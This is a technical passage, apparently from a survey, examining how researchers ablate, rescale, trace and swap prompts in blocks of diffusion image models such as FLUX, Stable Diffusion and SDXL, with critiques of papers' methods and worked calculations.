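During training, each block always received the sum of all earlier updates. Suppose one feature of a block's update averages 5 across prompts, with a standard deviation of 1. Bypassing the block sets that feature to 0, five standard deviations from its average, for every token and prompt. If the image is then badly degraded, the cause may be missing information about the prompt, or it may be that the later blocks are getting an input unlike anything in training. Normalisation can spread the problem to other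 features. Later blocks rescale each token's vector to a standard size before using it, so removing one very large feature makes all the others larger.

Mean replacement sets a feature to its average value, such as 5, which removes only its variation between prompts. The researcher should compute the average separately for each denoising step, because the gates change with the noise level, and separately for text and image tokens. Even then, the average can be a value that later blocks have rarely or never received. For example, if a feature is +1 for photographs and −1 for drawings, its mean is 0. Copying an update from another run uses a value that the block really produces, but it also brings in information about the other picture.

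The three large sweeps described below all use bypass, so each large drop they report could come from lost information or from unfamiliar input.

Ablating a block at only some steps can show when it matters, but the remaining steps may undo the damage. In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) add noise to the affected image tokens inside FLUX's attention layers to keep nudity out of its pictures. When they added noise only in the early steps, 9.3% of pictures still contained nudity, compared with 0.8% when they added it at every step. Repair by later steps could explain the difference, but more noise would probably remove more nudity anyway. A researcher can avoid the problem by taking the latent from an intact run, ablating the block for one step, and comparing the predicted velocities with and without the block. This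 measures the block's effect at that step before later steps can compensate for it, but it doesn't show how the finished picture changes.

### Which single blocks matter

Later studies of FLUX build on a sweep by Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Flow*. They had ChatGPT write 64 prompts and generated a reference picture for each. They then bypassed each of the 57 blocks of FLUX.1-dev in turn, for all 15 denoising steps, and generated the same 64 pictures again. The "vitality" of block $k$ is one minus the average DINOv2 similarity to the originals:

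$$\text{vitality}(k) = 1 - \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} \text{sim}\big(I_i,\; I_i^{\,\text{without } k}\big)$$

Blocks that score above a chosen threshold count as vital. FLUX.1-dev has ten: blocks 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56, counting from 0. In the sample pictures, bypassing block 0 produced pure noise, bypassing block 18 changed the overall structure and the identity of the subject, and bypassing block 56 changed texture and fine detail. Bypassing block 5 or block 52 changed the pictures only slightly.

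Avrahami and colleagues stress that the vital blocks are spread through the network, with no simple relation between vitality and depth. However, eight of the ten are in three places: the first three blocks, the last two double-stream blocks, and the last four blocks of the stack. The other two, blocks 25 and 28, depend on the similarity score used. When Avrahami and colleagues repeated the ranking with three other scores, the older DINO encoder gave the same ten blocks, but CLIP replaced 25 and 28 with 3 and 4, and LPIPS replaced them with 4 and 6. Under all four scores, FLUX is most sensitive at its two ends and where the block type changes. The change of block type is only one of several possible explanations for the drop at block 18.

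The supplement also allows a rough estimate of precision, because it lists a "variance" of the similarity for each block, such as 0.146 for block 18 and 0.086 for block 25. These are probably standard deviations, because variances that large would be hard to reconcile with average similarities above 0.8. If so, with 64 pictures, the standard errors would be about 0.018 and 0.011. Apart from the first few blocks, the averages lie between roughly 0.8 and 1, so the last places on the list are uncertain. Reusing the same prompts and seeds for every block makes comparisons between two blocks somewhat more precise.

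Vitality measures only a block's importance, because it records how much the picture changed and not which attribute changed. The vital block numbers also differ between models. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, they are 0, 7, 8 and 9.

Editing experiments in the same work provide some independent support. Avrahami and colleagues generated an original and an edited picture in parallel, and replaced the edited picture's image keys and values with the original's in selected blocks. When they did this in every block, the model copied the original and ignored the edit. When they did it only in the vital blocks, the model made the edit and kept the rest of the picture. When they did it only in the non-vital blocks, the result resembled the original much less, even though there are 47 of them. This suggests that the blocks that matter most when bypassed also matter for passing on a picture's content.

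Li and colleagues removed blocks one at a time from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, and also found the greatest sensitivity at the two ends, especially in blocks 0 to 5. They checked whether the pictures still had the requested attributes, so the greater sensitivity at the ends doesn't depend on using similarity as the measure. Removing a block from Qwen-Image usually made little difference, which they attribute to the strength of the model.

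Results for the same block can still disagree. Bypassing block 0 in FLUX.1-dev gave noise, but *Extending Transformer layers as Painters to DiT's* (2024), a community post on Hugging Face, reports that skipping it in FLUX.1-schnell, a version distilled to need very few steps, was "not catastrophic". Yang and colleagues left the block in place and added noise to the output of its text-to-text attention. They got plausible pictures that didn't match the prompt well, and concluded that the block prepares the text for the rest of the network. Preparing the text may be part of the block's role, but it can't be all of it if FLUX.1-dev produces only noise without the block.

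### Muting and doubling the text

Li and colleagues also left blocks in place and either zeroed ("muted") or doubled the text vectors those blocks received. For each prompt and seed, FLUX alone requires 172 pictures, which are the original plus three for each of its 57 blocks, one per intervention.

Muting a block's text input, by setting its text vectors to zero, usually did more damage than removing the whole block, particularly in the first 20 or so blocks. The study concludes that these models depend more on the text than on any single block. But muting may affect more than one block. Bypassing block 5 passes its text vectors to block 6 unchanged, whereas setting them to zero at the input to block 5 also removes them from every later block unless they are restored. If they aren't restored, muting an early block would do more harm than muting a late one even if all blocks used the text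 equally.

Text tokens stay in the attention calculation even when they are replaced with zeros. A key made of zeros gets a comparison score of 0, which the softmax turns into a positive share, so image tokens still give some of their attention to the text tokens. Excluding the text completely requires setting its scores to minus infinity.

Doubling the text vectors has a different complication. In Tokhchukov and colleagues' block equations, each block normalises its input before attention, which makes a doubled vector practically identical to the original. If the doubling happens at the block's input, it therefore hardly changes attention in that block. But the doubled vectors continue to later blocks, where updates of ordinary size change them half as much in proportion to their size. The picture could then improve because an early form of the text was preserved, so an improvement wouldn't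 show that the doubled block was the one using the text.

### Similar curves mean sensitivity, not specialisation

General damage could explain why Li and colleagues found similar curves for colour, shape and spatial relations. Suppose that intervening on block $k$ does an amount of damage $d_k$ to the picture, and that attribute $a$ has its own fragility $c_a$. Then the drop in each attribute is

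$$\Delta_{a,k} \approx c_a\, d_k$$

and the three curves have the same shape, differing only in height. They show how sensitive the picture is to each block, but a low point on the colour curve is no reason to call that block a colour block. Specialisation would appear in what is left after fitting this formula, for instance a block where colour falls more than predicted and shape falls less. The leftover pattern would also have to recur on a second set of prompts.

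The scoring makes the curves more alike than they might otherwise be. Li and colleagues told the vision-language model to answer "No" about an object's colour if the object was not visible, and "No" about a spatial relation if the objects were unclear. A block whose removal makes a red apple disappear therefore lowers the scores for both colour and position, which could hide real specialisation. Scoring colour only in pictures that contain the apple would help, but it would leave the most damaged pictures out of the comparison.

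The first version of the paper, *Unraveling MMDiT Blocks*, interpreted the blocks quite differently. Using 333 prompts about colour, spatial relations and "amount" (the number of objects), it claimed that earlier blocks handle colour and spatial relations while later ones influence amount. The later version replaces amount with shape, nearly doubles the number of prompts and emphasises how similar the curves are. Because the new comparison omits amount, the only attribute that had seemed different, it doesn't refute the original claim about amount.

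The evidence for that claim was thin, however. A separate counting model scored amount, while the vision-language model scored colour and spatial relations, so the difference could come partly from the scorers. For FLUX, the first version chose these blocks for strengthening the text:

| Attribute | Chosen blocks |
|---|---|
| Colour | 2, 8, 14, 20, 28 |
| Spatial relations | 2, 7, 14, 20, 27 |
| Amount | 32, 37, 45, 49, 54 |

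The sets of blocks chosen for colour and spatial relations are almost identical. The blocks are spaced apart partly because the method spread its choices through the network and avoided neighbours. For counting, Li and colleagues later report that strengthening the whole prompt slightly lowered the scores of all three models, and that scores rose only when they strengthened just the words for the objects and their number.

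They also ran a useful control on FLUX by strengthening the text in five randomly chosen blocks.

| Blocks with stronger text | Colour | Shape | 2D spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7322 | 0.4908 | 0.2935 |
| Five random | 0.7624 | 0.5072 | 0.3119 |
| Five chosen | 0.7804 | 0.5482 | 0.3280 |
| All | 0.2360 | 0.2736 | 0.0495 |

Strengthening the text in random blocks produced 63% of the gain in colour that the chosen five produced, 29% of the gain in shape and 53% of the gain in spatial relations. Choosing the blocks helped, but much of the improvement came from strengthening the text in any few blocks. Repeating the test with many random sets would show how often a random set does as well as the chosen five.

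### Turning a block up or down

Rescaling a block tests the range between leaving it intact and removing it. Tokhchukov and colleagues multiplied the update of each FLUX block by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 or 1.5. They used 64 prompts with five seeds and scored the images with ImageReward. For every block, at least one factor gave a higher score than the original factor of 1. They conclude that the blocks of a trained model are not optimally weighted.

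Let $R_k(s)$ be the average score when block $k$ is scaled by $s$. Training reduced the error in the predicted velocity and did not optimize $R_k$ directly, so there is no reason to expect $R_k$ to peak at exactly $s = 1$. If its slope there isn't zero, some factor slightly above or below 1 must give a higher score. Finding such a factor is therefore not very surprising, and the size of the gain and whether it is real are more informative.

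Choosing the best of six alternatives on the same prompts also favours lucky results. If the factor made no difference and all seven averages were equally noisy, the original would come first for only about one block in seven. All 57 comparisons use the same set of original pictures, so an unlucky set could make many blocks appear to benefit.

Better evidence supports their full method, which tunes all the factors together. With one factor per block, FLUX's average score on separate test prompts rose from 11.41 to 13.29 on HPSv3, the preference model used for tuning, and from 1.15 to 1.17 on ImageReward, which was not used for tuning. When human users compared the two versions, 52% preferred the tuned FLUX overall and 41% preferred the original. Rescaling blocks can therefore improve pictures, at least modestly. But preference scores don't measure what changed in the pictures, so they can't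 establish what any block does.

Researchers could learn more about a block's role from rescaling if they scored separate attributes at each scaling factor. If a block contributes to a watercolour style, the style should weaken steadily as $s$ falls from 1 to 0.5, while the number and position of the objects stay the same. Small changes like these also keep the inputs to later blocks closer to those they received in training.

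### When other blocks make up for a missing one

Suppose the intact model produces the requested style in 80% of pictures. Removing either block A or block B alone lowers this to 79%, but removing both lowers it to 30%.

A sweep of single blocks would give A and B an effect of 0.01 each and probably dismiss them as unimportant. If their effects simply added up, removing both would leave 0.78. The difference between the actual and the expected score is the interaction:

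$$0.30 - (0.79 + 0.79 - 0.80) = -0.48$$

Removing B after A has an effect of 0.49, 49 times its effect in the intact model. Neither block is necessary, but the model needs at least one of them. A single-block sweep can't detect this because it always leaves the other block in place. The Shapley value can divide the credit by averaging a block's effect over the possible orders of removal. Here each block gets $(0.01 + 0.49)/2 = 0.25$, which adds up to the total loss of 0.50.

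At least three explanations fit these numbers. Both blocks may always supply the style, with either one being enough. Or bypassing A may change B's input so that B does work it normally doesn't do. To distinguish between these two, a researcher can record B's update in the intact run, bypass A, and insert the recorded update in place of B's new one. If the score stays at 0.79, B was already supplying enough. If it falls well below that, the change in B's update was making up for the loss of A. Third, later blocks may still work with one update missing but not with two, whatever the updates contain. Replacing both updates with their means would test this. If the score stayed near 0.78, that would suggest that unfamiliar input had caused most of the drop.

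Yang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in FLUX, whose blocks they number from 1 within each type. When they disturbed any one of double-stream blocks 2 to 19, the pictures still contained the requested words "hello world". Removing all 18 blocks left plausible pictures that no longer matched the prompt. When they disturbed any one of single-stream blocks 1 to 37, later blocks could compensate, but bypassing all 37 severely damaged the match with the prompt. Skipping the final single-stream block mainly affected colour and fine texture. They conclude that the intermediate blocks are largely interchangeable and build up the meaning of the prompt together.

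The evidence consists of sample images without scores, and the single-block and group tests may not be equivalent. The single-block tests are mostly described as "perturbing" a block, and the group tests as "removing" or "bypassing" blocks. If perturbing is milder, part of the difference in results comes from the method rather than from compensation by other blocks.

The result is also hard to reconcile with *Stable Flow*. Double-stream blocks 2 to 19 are blocks 1 to 18 when counting from 0, and Avrahami and colleagues found that block 1 was the most vital block in the network. Removing it produced pictures with almost no similarity to the originals. It would be odd if removing block 1 alone ruined the picture but removing it with 17 others left a plausible one. Yang and colleagues analyse these blocks through their text-to-text attention, so they may have removed only that part. In that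 case, the finding concerns how the text is processed and doesn't show that whole blocks are interchangeable.

### What it costs to test pairs and groups

A complete search for pairs like A and B takes a lot of computing time. The following estimates for FLUX assume 64 pictures per combination, as in *Stable Flow*, and 13.1 seconds per picture, which Li and colleagues measured on an Nvidia H100 processor.

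| Blocks removed together | Combinations | Pictures | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 3,648 | 13 hours |
| 2 | 1,596 | 102,144 | 15.5 days |
| 3 | 29,260 | 1,872,640 | 284 days |

With the 633 prompts and five seeds that Li and colleagues used, testing the pairs alone would take about two years on one processor. A Bonferroni correction for 1,596 tests would also lower the significance threshold for each to about 0.00003. A laboratory with many processors and a small set of prompts could test the pairs, but larger combinations soon become impractical.

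Removing groups of adjacent blocks takes fewer runs than removing every pair. There are 53 windows of five adjacent blocks, and a researcher can split any window that matters into smaller parts. This finds interacting blocks only if they are close together. A researcher can also remove random sets of five and estimate the effects of blocks and pairs by regression. Each set contains ten pairs, so covering every pair once takes at least 160 sets, and estimating the interactions well takes many more.

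Removing a larger group of blocks takes the remaining blocks further from the conditions they were trained in. Removing 37 of 57 blocks would probably harm most abilities, so a loss of text alignment doesn't by itself show that these 37 blocks handle text. A fair control is to remove other groups with the same number of blocks and updates of similar size. If only the original group's removal breaks the match with the prompt, that supports the claim that its blocks handle text.

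### Changing the order

If middle blocks are interchangeable, changing their order should have little effect on the output. *Transformer Layers as Painters*, a study of language models by Sakana AI and Emergence AI, introduced tests of this. *Extending Transformer layers as Painters to DiT's* applies them to FLUX.1-schnell, Stable Diffusion 3 and AuraFlow, another open model. It relies on five prompts and visual inspection, so only the big differences mean much.

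Skipping a few middle blocks did the least harm. In FLUX, skipping some of the middle double-stream blocks preserved the main ideas of the prompt but changed details. For example, pink glasses appeared on the dog instead of the cat. Replacing the middle group with repeated runs of one block severely damaged the image in FLUX. In Stable Diffusion 3, this did less harm in the later part of the middle group than in the earlier part. Reversing the order of the blocks preserved some of the prompt's content in FLUX's double-stream blocks but ruined the image in its single-stream blocks. In Stable Diffusion 3, reversing the middle group preserved the content but lost much of the visual quality.

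The most interesting test ran the middle blocks in parallel, each on the same input, and averaged their outputs. For $n$ blocks this gives

$$x_{\text{out}} = x + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} u_k(x)$$

so the group adds only about $1/n$ as much as it normally would. In FLUX the pictures failed. A failure here doesn't show that order matters, because the total update is also much too small. Feeding the average back through the same parallel blocks, again and again, restores some of the missing amount without restoring the order. With this change FLUX recovered most of its ability when the double-stream blocks ran in parallel, but not when the single-stream blocks did. Order therefore seems to matter less among the middle double-stream blocks. This fits the view of Yang and colleagues for those blocks, but not their claim that the intermediate single-stream blocks are interchangeable too.

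### Pruning

Pruning removes blocks permanently to save time. In one test, Li and colleagues removed blocks 30, 40 and 50 from FLUX and also skipped part of the guidance computation at some steps. The time per picture on an H100 fell from 13.1 to 11.3 seconds (14%), and the aesthetic score, averaged over different pictures, fell from 6.19 to 6.10. The three removed blocks, out of 57, account for only about 5% of the computation, so most of the saving must have come from the skipped guidance. Li and colleagues note that details can change even when overall quality and the match with the prompt stay about the same.

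Such a result shows that a model can do without these three blocks, as measured by the scores used. The blocks may still have contributed to the original model, because nine intact blocks lay between each removed block and the next and could have compensated for the loss. Removing blocks 30, 31 and 32 instead would save about as much time but could do far more harm if nearby blocks are the ones that compensate. Many pruning methods also retrain the model after removing blocks. The remaining blocks then learn to do the work of the missing ones, so the retrained model's quality is poor evidence of what the removed blocks did in the original.

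## Causal tracing and prompt swapping

Removing a block removes all of its functions, including those unrelated to the attribute under study. Causal tracing and prompt swapping are more selective because they leave every block running and change only some of the information passing through them. In causal tracing, a researcher corrupts the prompt, then looks for a layer where restoring the original activations also restores the picture. In prompt swapping, the researcher gives a few layers a different prompt and checks whether the picture changes to match it.

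### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

Causal tracing compares three runs from the same seed. Take the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh".

1. In the clean run, the model generates the picture normally. The researcher records each layer's activations at every denoising step.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh" before they enter the text encoder. The picture loses the style.
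3. In the restored run, the researcher corrupts the prompt again but overwrites the activations of one layer with those from the clean run, at every step.

If $S$ is a score for how well the picture matches the original prompt, the indirect effect of layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{IE}_\ell = S_{\text{restored},\,\ell} - S_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The term "indirect effect" comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the prompt and the intermediate variable is the layer. Suppose the clean run scores 0.30, the corrupted run 0.20 and the restored run 0.28. The indirect effect is the restored score minus the corrupted score, or 0.08, so restoring this layer recovers 80% of the 0.10 lost to corruption.

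A large indirect effect shows that the layer's clean activations are sufficient to bring the style back, not that they are necessary.

### Many layers in the U-Net, one in the text encoder

Researchers first used causal tracing on language models, where the results suggested that facts are stored in a few neighbouring feed-forward layers. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They traced 70 layers in the U-Net, including convolutional ones, with 560 prompts each for style and colour, 168 for objects and 56 for actions. They left out viewpoint and the number of objects because the intact model often got these wrong, and there is nothing to restore if the clean picture lacks the attribute.

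A layer counted as causal if restoring it raised the CLIP score above a cut-off. To set the cut-off, people looked at the results for ten prompts per attribute and marked the layers that brought the attribute back when restored. The lowest average score among those layers became the cut-off, so the number of causal layers depends partly on this choice.

The U-Net had causal layers throughout, with more in the half that enlarges the latent. Their positions differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer was causal for style but not for objects, colour or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle was causal only for actions. Basu and colleagues conclude that the U-Net stores its knowledge in many places.

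The first self-attention layer would be a strange place to store styles, however, because it runs before the first cross-attention layer. At the first denoising step, nothing from the prompt has reached it, so its activations are the same in the clean and corrupted runs. From the second step onwards they differ, because the whole network has moved the clean latent towards Van Gogh's style. Restoring its activations at every step therefore feeds parts of the clean picture into the corrupted run. This can bring the style back even if the layer stores nothing about Van Gogh and only passes on what is already in the latent.

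Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They restored a single convolutional layer and replaced the whole prompt with noise in every cross-attention layer after it, and the right object still came back in their sample pictures. A one-step comparison from a shared latent, like the one suggested for ablation, would be a cleaner test. In that comparison, the first self-attention layer would have an indirect effect of exactly zero.

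In the text encoder, they found only one causal state, the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in this example). It was the same for all four attributes. The layer's early position may partly explain why it is the only one. In CLIP's text encoder, each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the noise spreads from "Gogh" to the tokens after it, layer by layer. After the first attention layer is restored, the repaired vector can still reach those tokens through the eleven remaining attention layers, whereas restoring a late layer doesn't remove noise that has already spread.

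### Editing the text encoder

Basu and colleagues used this state to edit the model. Their method, Diff-QuickFix, changes one weight matrix $W$ in the first self-attention layer of the text encoder so that "Van Gogh" produces the output that "painting" used to produce:

$$\min_W \sum_i \lVert W k_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W - W'\rVert^2$$

Here $k_i$ is the input to the matrix for a phrase that contains "Van Gogh", $v_i$ is the original matrix's output for the replacement, and $W'$ is the original matrix. The second term keeps the change small. The solution is a formula, so the edit takes less than a second:

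$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The edits worked in the first self-attention layer but not in any of the other eleven. In one test of outdated facts, the CLIP score between pictures of "the President of the United States" and the intended answer, Joe Biden, rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The score for the old answer, Donald Trump, fell from 0.28 to 0.23. Scores for neighbouring concepts, such as Monet after Van Gogh was removed, hardly changed.

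The edit changed what a particular phrase produces, but the U-Net could still draw the removed style or object. After Van Gogh was removed, the prompt "Starry Night painting" still produced his style. After the Eiffel Tower was replaced with the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in views of Paris. The edit's success is therefore good evidence that the phrase acts through this layer, but poor evidence that the layer stores the knowledge of how to paint like Van Gogh.

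### Giving a few layers a different prompt

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found the single causal state in the text encoder again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SDXL, which has two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd IF, a U-Net model with a T5 encoder. In SDXL's U-Net, only about 5% of layers were causal, and in DeepFloyd's none clearly was.

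LocoGen uses prompt swapping to find which cross-attention layers of a U-Net control an attribute such as style. *P+* (2023) had already given each of these layers its own prompt, to control pictures more finely. In LocoGen, a chosen group of layers receives the vectors of a replacement prompt, such as "a house in the style of painting", while the other cross-attention layers receive those of the original prompt, which asks for the style of Van Gogh. If the Van Gogh style disappears, the group controls it.

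For a group of $m$ adjacent layers starting at layer $j$, the direct effect is

$$\text{DE}_j = S_{\text{original prompt everywhere}} - S_{\text{replacement in layers } j \text{ to } j+m-1}$$

"Direct" means the researcher changes the layers' own text input. The effect still passes through all later layers and steps before reaching the picture. LocoGen makes the swap only in the prompted pass, so classifier-free guidance also multiplies the effect.

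The search works as follows:

1. Choose a group size $m$, starting small.
2. For every possible starting layer, generate pictures for a set of prompts with the replacement in that window.
3. For style and objects, pick the window whose pictures match the original prompt least, according to CLIP. For facts, pick the window whose pictures best match the new answer.
4. If the score doesn't reach a set threshold, increase $m$ and repeat.

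The table gives the first layer of the best window.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 12 for Van Gogh, 16 for Monet | varies with the prompt | 12 for the US president, 6 for the British monarch |

In SDXL, three adjacent cross-attention layers out of 70 were enough to control style, and five were enough to control objects. These counts include only cross-attention layers, so they don't correspond directly to SDXL's named blocks. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the particular artist or person, so that model has no fixed "style layer".

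OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from Midjourney, gave the same locations as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that the architecture determines the locations more than the training data does. But fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so OpenJourney could have inherited the locations. Comparing two models with the same architecture that were trained separately would be a better test.

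### How completely the swap removed the attribute

Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures and rated, from 1 to 5, how far the attribute had changed. LocoGen's headline success rate of 92.58% counts every rating above 1 as a success. For style, a 5 meant that the swap had removed the style as far as possible. Only 14% of style ratings were 5, though 64% were at least 3. For facts, 59% were 5. The raters saw no pictures from swaps in other windows of layers, so the study can't show how much of the change was specific to the chosen layers.

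The replacement prompt matters too. LocoGen's main description keeps the object and changes only the style, but the paper's appendix gives the style replacement as just "a painting", which also drops the object. The score against "a house in the style of Van Gogh" could then fall because the picture no longer contains a house, and a window that controls objects might be mistaken for one that controls style.

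The same paper introduced LocoEdit, which edits the key and value matrices in the chosen layers with a formula much like the one above. It removed styles and objects and updated facts in the Stable Diffusion models and SDXL, but its effect on style was smaller in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL than in 1.5. On 320 ordinary prompts, the average CLIP score barely changed after a style edit (30.04 to 29.99) and fell to 29.40 after an object edit.

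In DeepFloyd, the edits produced meaningless pictures, even in layers where swapping the prompt had worked. Basu and colleagues blame the text encoder, T5, in which tokens attend in both directions, so information about Van Gogh spreads to tokens that the edit doesn't touch. If they are right, the failed edits are weak evidence about whether LocoGen found the right layers.

### How one model can be both distributed and localised

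For Stable Diffusion, causal tracing suggested that an attribute is spread across the U-Net, while prompt swapping traced it to two or three layers. Both results can be correct. In a hypothetical ten-layer network, the words "Van Gogh" might affect the picture only through layer 4. The image activations would carry the style from that layer on, so restoring them at layer 5, 7 or 9 might bring the style back, and causal tracing would find many layers. Changing the prompt in layer 7 would have no effect because that layer takes nothing from those words, so prompt swapping would find only layer 4.

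The 2023 study also covered more of the network than LocoGen, tracing self-attention, feed-forward and convolutional layers as well as cross-attention. LocoGen can find only cross-attention layers, because only they receive the prompt. It finds where the words enter the model, but the computation that turns them into swirling brushstrokes may happen elsewhere.

Prompt swapping can also miss layers that compensate for each other. For example, layers 10 and 50 of SDXL might each be able to supply the style, but no window of five adjacent layers contains both. LocoGen tests 66 windows of five layers in SDXL, out of about 12.1 million possible sets of five. Testing only adjacent layers makes the search feasible but prevents it from finding sets of scattered layers. A finding that three adjacent layers control style therefore partly reflects the choice to test only adjacent layers.

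### Moving the layout from one picture to another

Causal tracing copies activations from a clean run into a corrupted one. Copying also works between two intact runs with different prompts. *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) does this with the skip connections of Stable Diffusion 2. Its method, SkipInject, generates picture A and stores the features from each of the twelve skip connections at every step. It then generates picture B from the same noise with a different prompt, replacing some of B's skip features with A's.

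Connections 4 and 5, counting outwards from the middle of the U-Net, had the clearest effect. With an elephant as picture A and a zebra as picture B, the result had the elephant's outline and savannah background but kept the zebra's stripes and colours. Connection 5 alone did very little, and connection 4 alone transferred only the main object's shape. Together they set the whole layout, which testing each connection separately would have missed.

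The connections nearest the middle had little effect, and connections 7 to 9 produced distortions. Transplanting during the first half of the noise schedule determined the main object, while transplanting during the second half determined the background.

These findings rest on example pictures. Schaerf and colleagues also ran benchmarks, which measure how well SkipInject edits pictures but offer some support for the role of connection 5. In the style-transfer benchmark, transplanting both connections instead of connection 4 alone reduced the LPIPS distance to the source picture from 0.67 to 0.57. It also reduced the match with the requested style from 28.55 to 26.27.

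As with the first self-attention layer, the transplanted features come from a latent that the whole network has updated over many steps. The experiment therefore shows that layout information passes through connections 4 and 5, but earlier layers may have computed it. FLUX has no long skip connections, so the finding has no direct counterpart there.

### Swapping prompts in a diffusion transformer

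Swapping the prompt is easy in a U-Net because every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors. In an MMDiT such as FLUX, the text vectors that reach block 30 have already gone through 30 updates, so fresh vectors from the text encoder would be unlike anything that block received in training.

The solution is to run two passes in parallel, one with the original prompt and one with the replacement. At block 30, the researcher copies the text vectors from the second pass, which have gone through the same 30 blocks, into the first. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) do this in FLUX in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, for example with the prompts "the Batman inside a snow globe" and "a character inside a snow globe".

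Like muting the text block by block, this swap can affect more than the chosen blocks. Unless the researcher restores the original text after the chosen block, all later blocks receive text that began as the replacement prompt. Zarei and colleagues describe overwriting the text but not restoring it, so
swapping the prompt in a "small" set of FLUX blocks might change it for much of the network, particularly if the set includes early blocks.

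Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, use a narrower intervention that comes closer to testing one layer at a time. They store the text keys and values from the second run and insert them into a single attention layer of the first. The text vectors themselves continue to the next block, changed only by what that layer's attention adds.

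### Which layers control written words

Staniszewski and colleagues tested which layers determine the words that appear in a picture, such as the lettering on a sign. Written words are a convenient target because, unlike style, they have a right answer. The researchers generated pictures from prompts such as "A sign that says 'summer'", inserted the keys and values for a different word into one layer at a time, and read the sign with text-recognition software. They avoided vision-language models because these tend to predict the word from the context.

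Layer 10 of 24 stood out in Stable Diffusion 3, layer 17 of 22 in DeepFloyd, and layers 55, 56 and 57 of 70 in SDXL. These layers contain less than 1% of each model's weights. The next table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the letters in the picture matched each word before and after the researchers inserted the new word into these layers.

| Model | Original word, before | New word, before | Original word, after | New word, after |
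|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.354 | 0.206 | 0.194 | 0.324 |
| DeepFloyd | 0.554 | 0.244 | 0.260 | 0.475 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.544 | 0.231 | 0.266 | 0.333 |

Different words share letters, so the new word scores above 0.2 by chance even before the change. In all three models, the original word's score falls almost to that level after the change, so the chosen layers are close to necessary for writing it.

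If the swapped layers were fully sufficient to determine the written text, the new word's score would rise to about what the original word scored before the swap. It rises 80% of the way in SDXL, since $(0.324-0.206)/(0.354-0.206) = 0.80$, 75% in DeepFloyd, and only 33% in Stable Diffusion 3. Swapping the prompt at layer 10 of Stable Diffusion 3 can stop the model from writing the old word but often doesn't make it write the new one, perhaps because the other 23 layers still receive the old word.

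The study also includes a good test of specificity, in which the inserted prompt described a different scene as well as a different word. The words changed, but the scene stayed close to the original. In SDXL, the picture's CLIP score with the original scene was 0.724, almost the same as the 0.727 before the change, while its score with the new scene was 0.440.

If both papers number SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers in the same way, written words depend on layers 55–57 and artistic style on layers 45–47. That would be half of a double dissociation. Completing it would require swapping the prompt in each set of layers and scoring both written words and style.

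### Ranking blocks by attention contribution

Trying every window is slow, so Zarei and colleagues use attention to predict which blocks matter and then check the prediction by swapping prompts. For image token $i$ and text token $j$ in a given block, the attention contribution is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_{h=1}^{H} a^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j\, W^h_o \Big\rVert_2$$

where $a^h_{i,j}$ is the share of attention that the image token gives to the text token in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the text token's value, and $W^h_o$ is the matrix that converts the head's result back into a token vector. The formula measures how much the text token adds to the image token. With one head, a share of 0.2 and a converted value of length 10 gives a contribution of 2. A share of 0.4 and a length of 2 gives only 0.8, so a map of the attention shares alone would rank these two the wrong way round.

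The method averages the contribution of the target words ("the Batman") in each block over image tokens, prompts and seeds, and ranks the blocks by this average. It then checks the ranking by replacing the prompt in the top $K$ blocks. The ranking and the check use separate sets of prompts.

Two details could distort the ranking in FLUX. The published formula leaves out the gate, so it could assign a large contribution to a block whose gate is nearly closed. It also divides attention among text tokens only, as cross-attention does, whereas in joint attention image tokens receive a share too. Applied to FLUX as written, the formula would overrate blocks in which image tokens attend mostly to each other.

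Zarei and colleagues tested the transformers PixArt-α (28 blocks, with cross-attention), FLUX (57 blocks) and SANA (10 blocks). Their targets included 1,108 artists, 31 copyrighted characters, 30 celebrities, 20 landmarks and 40 animals. The important blocks were concentrated in a narrow part of SANA and more scattered in PixArt-α.

In FLUX, swapping the prompt in only two blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters. In evaluations with the vision-language model LLaVA, characters, landmarks and celebrities disappeared much faster than animals as $K$ increased. The study concludes that knowledge about animals is more widely distributed.

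The replacement prompts offer another explanation. "A character" seldom produces Batman, but "an animal standing on a mountain cliff" might well produce a goat or a big cat. Some animals would then survive the swap even if every block received the replacement. To allow for this, a researcher can compare the drop after $K$ blocks with the drop after a swap in all blocks:

$$R(K) = \frac{S(0) - S(K)}{S(0) - S(\text{all})}$$

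If $R(K)$ rose equally fast for animals and characters, the difference between them would come from the replacement prompts. Zarei and colleagues plot the CLIP scores that result from swapping all blocks, but they compare the categories using unadjusted LLaVA scores.

### Some artists need more blocks than others

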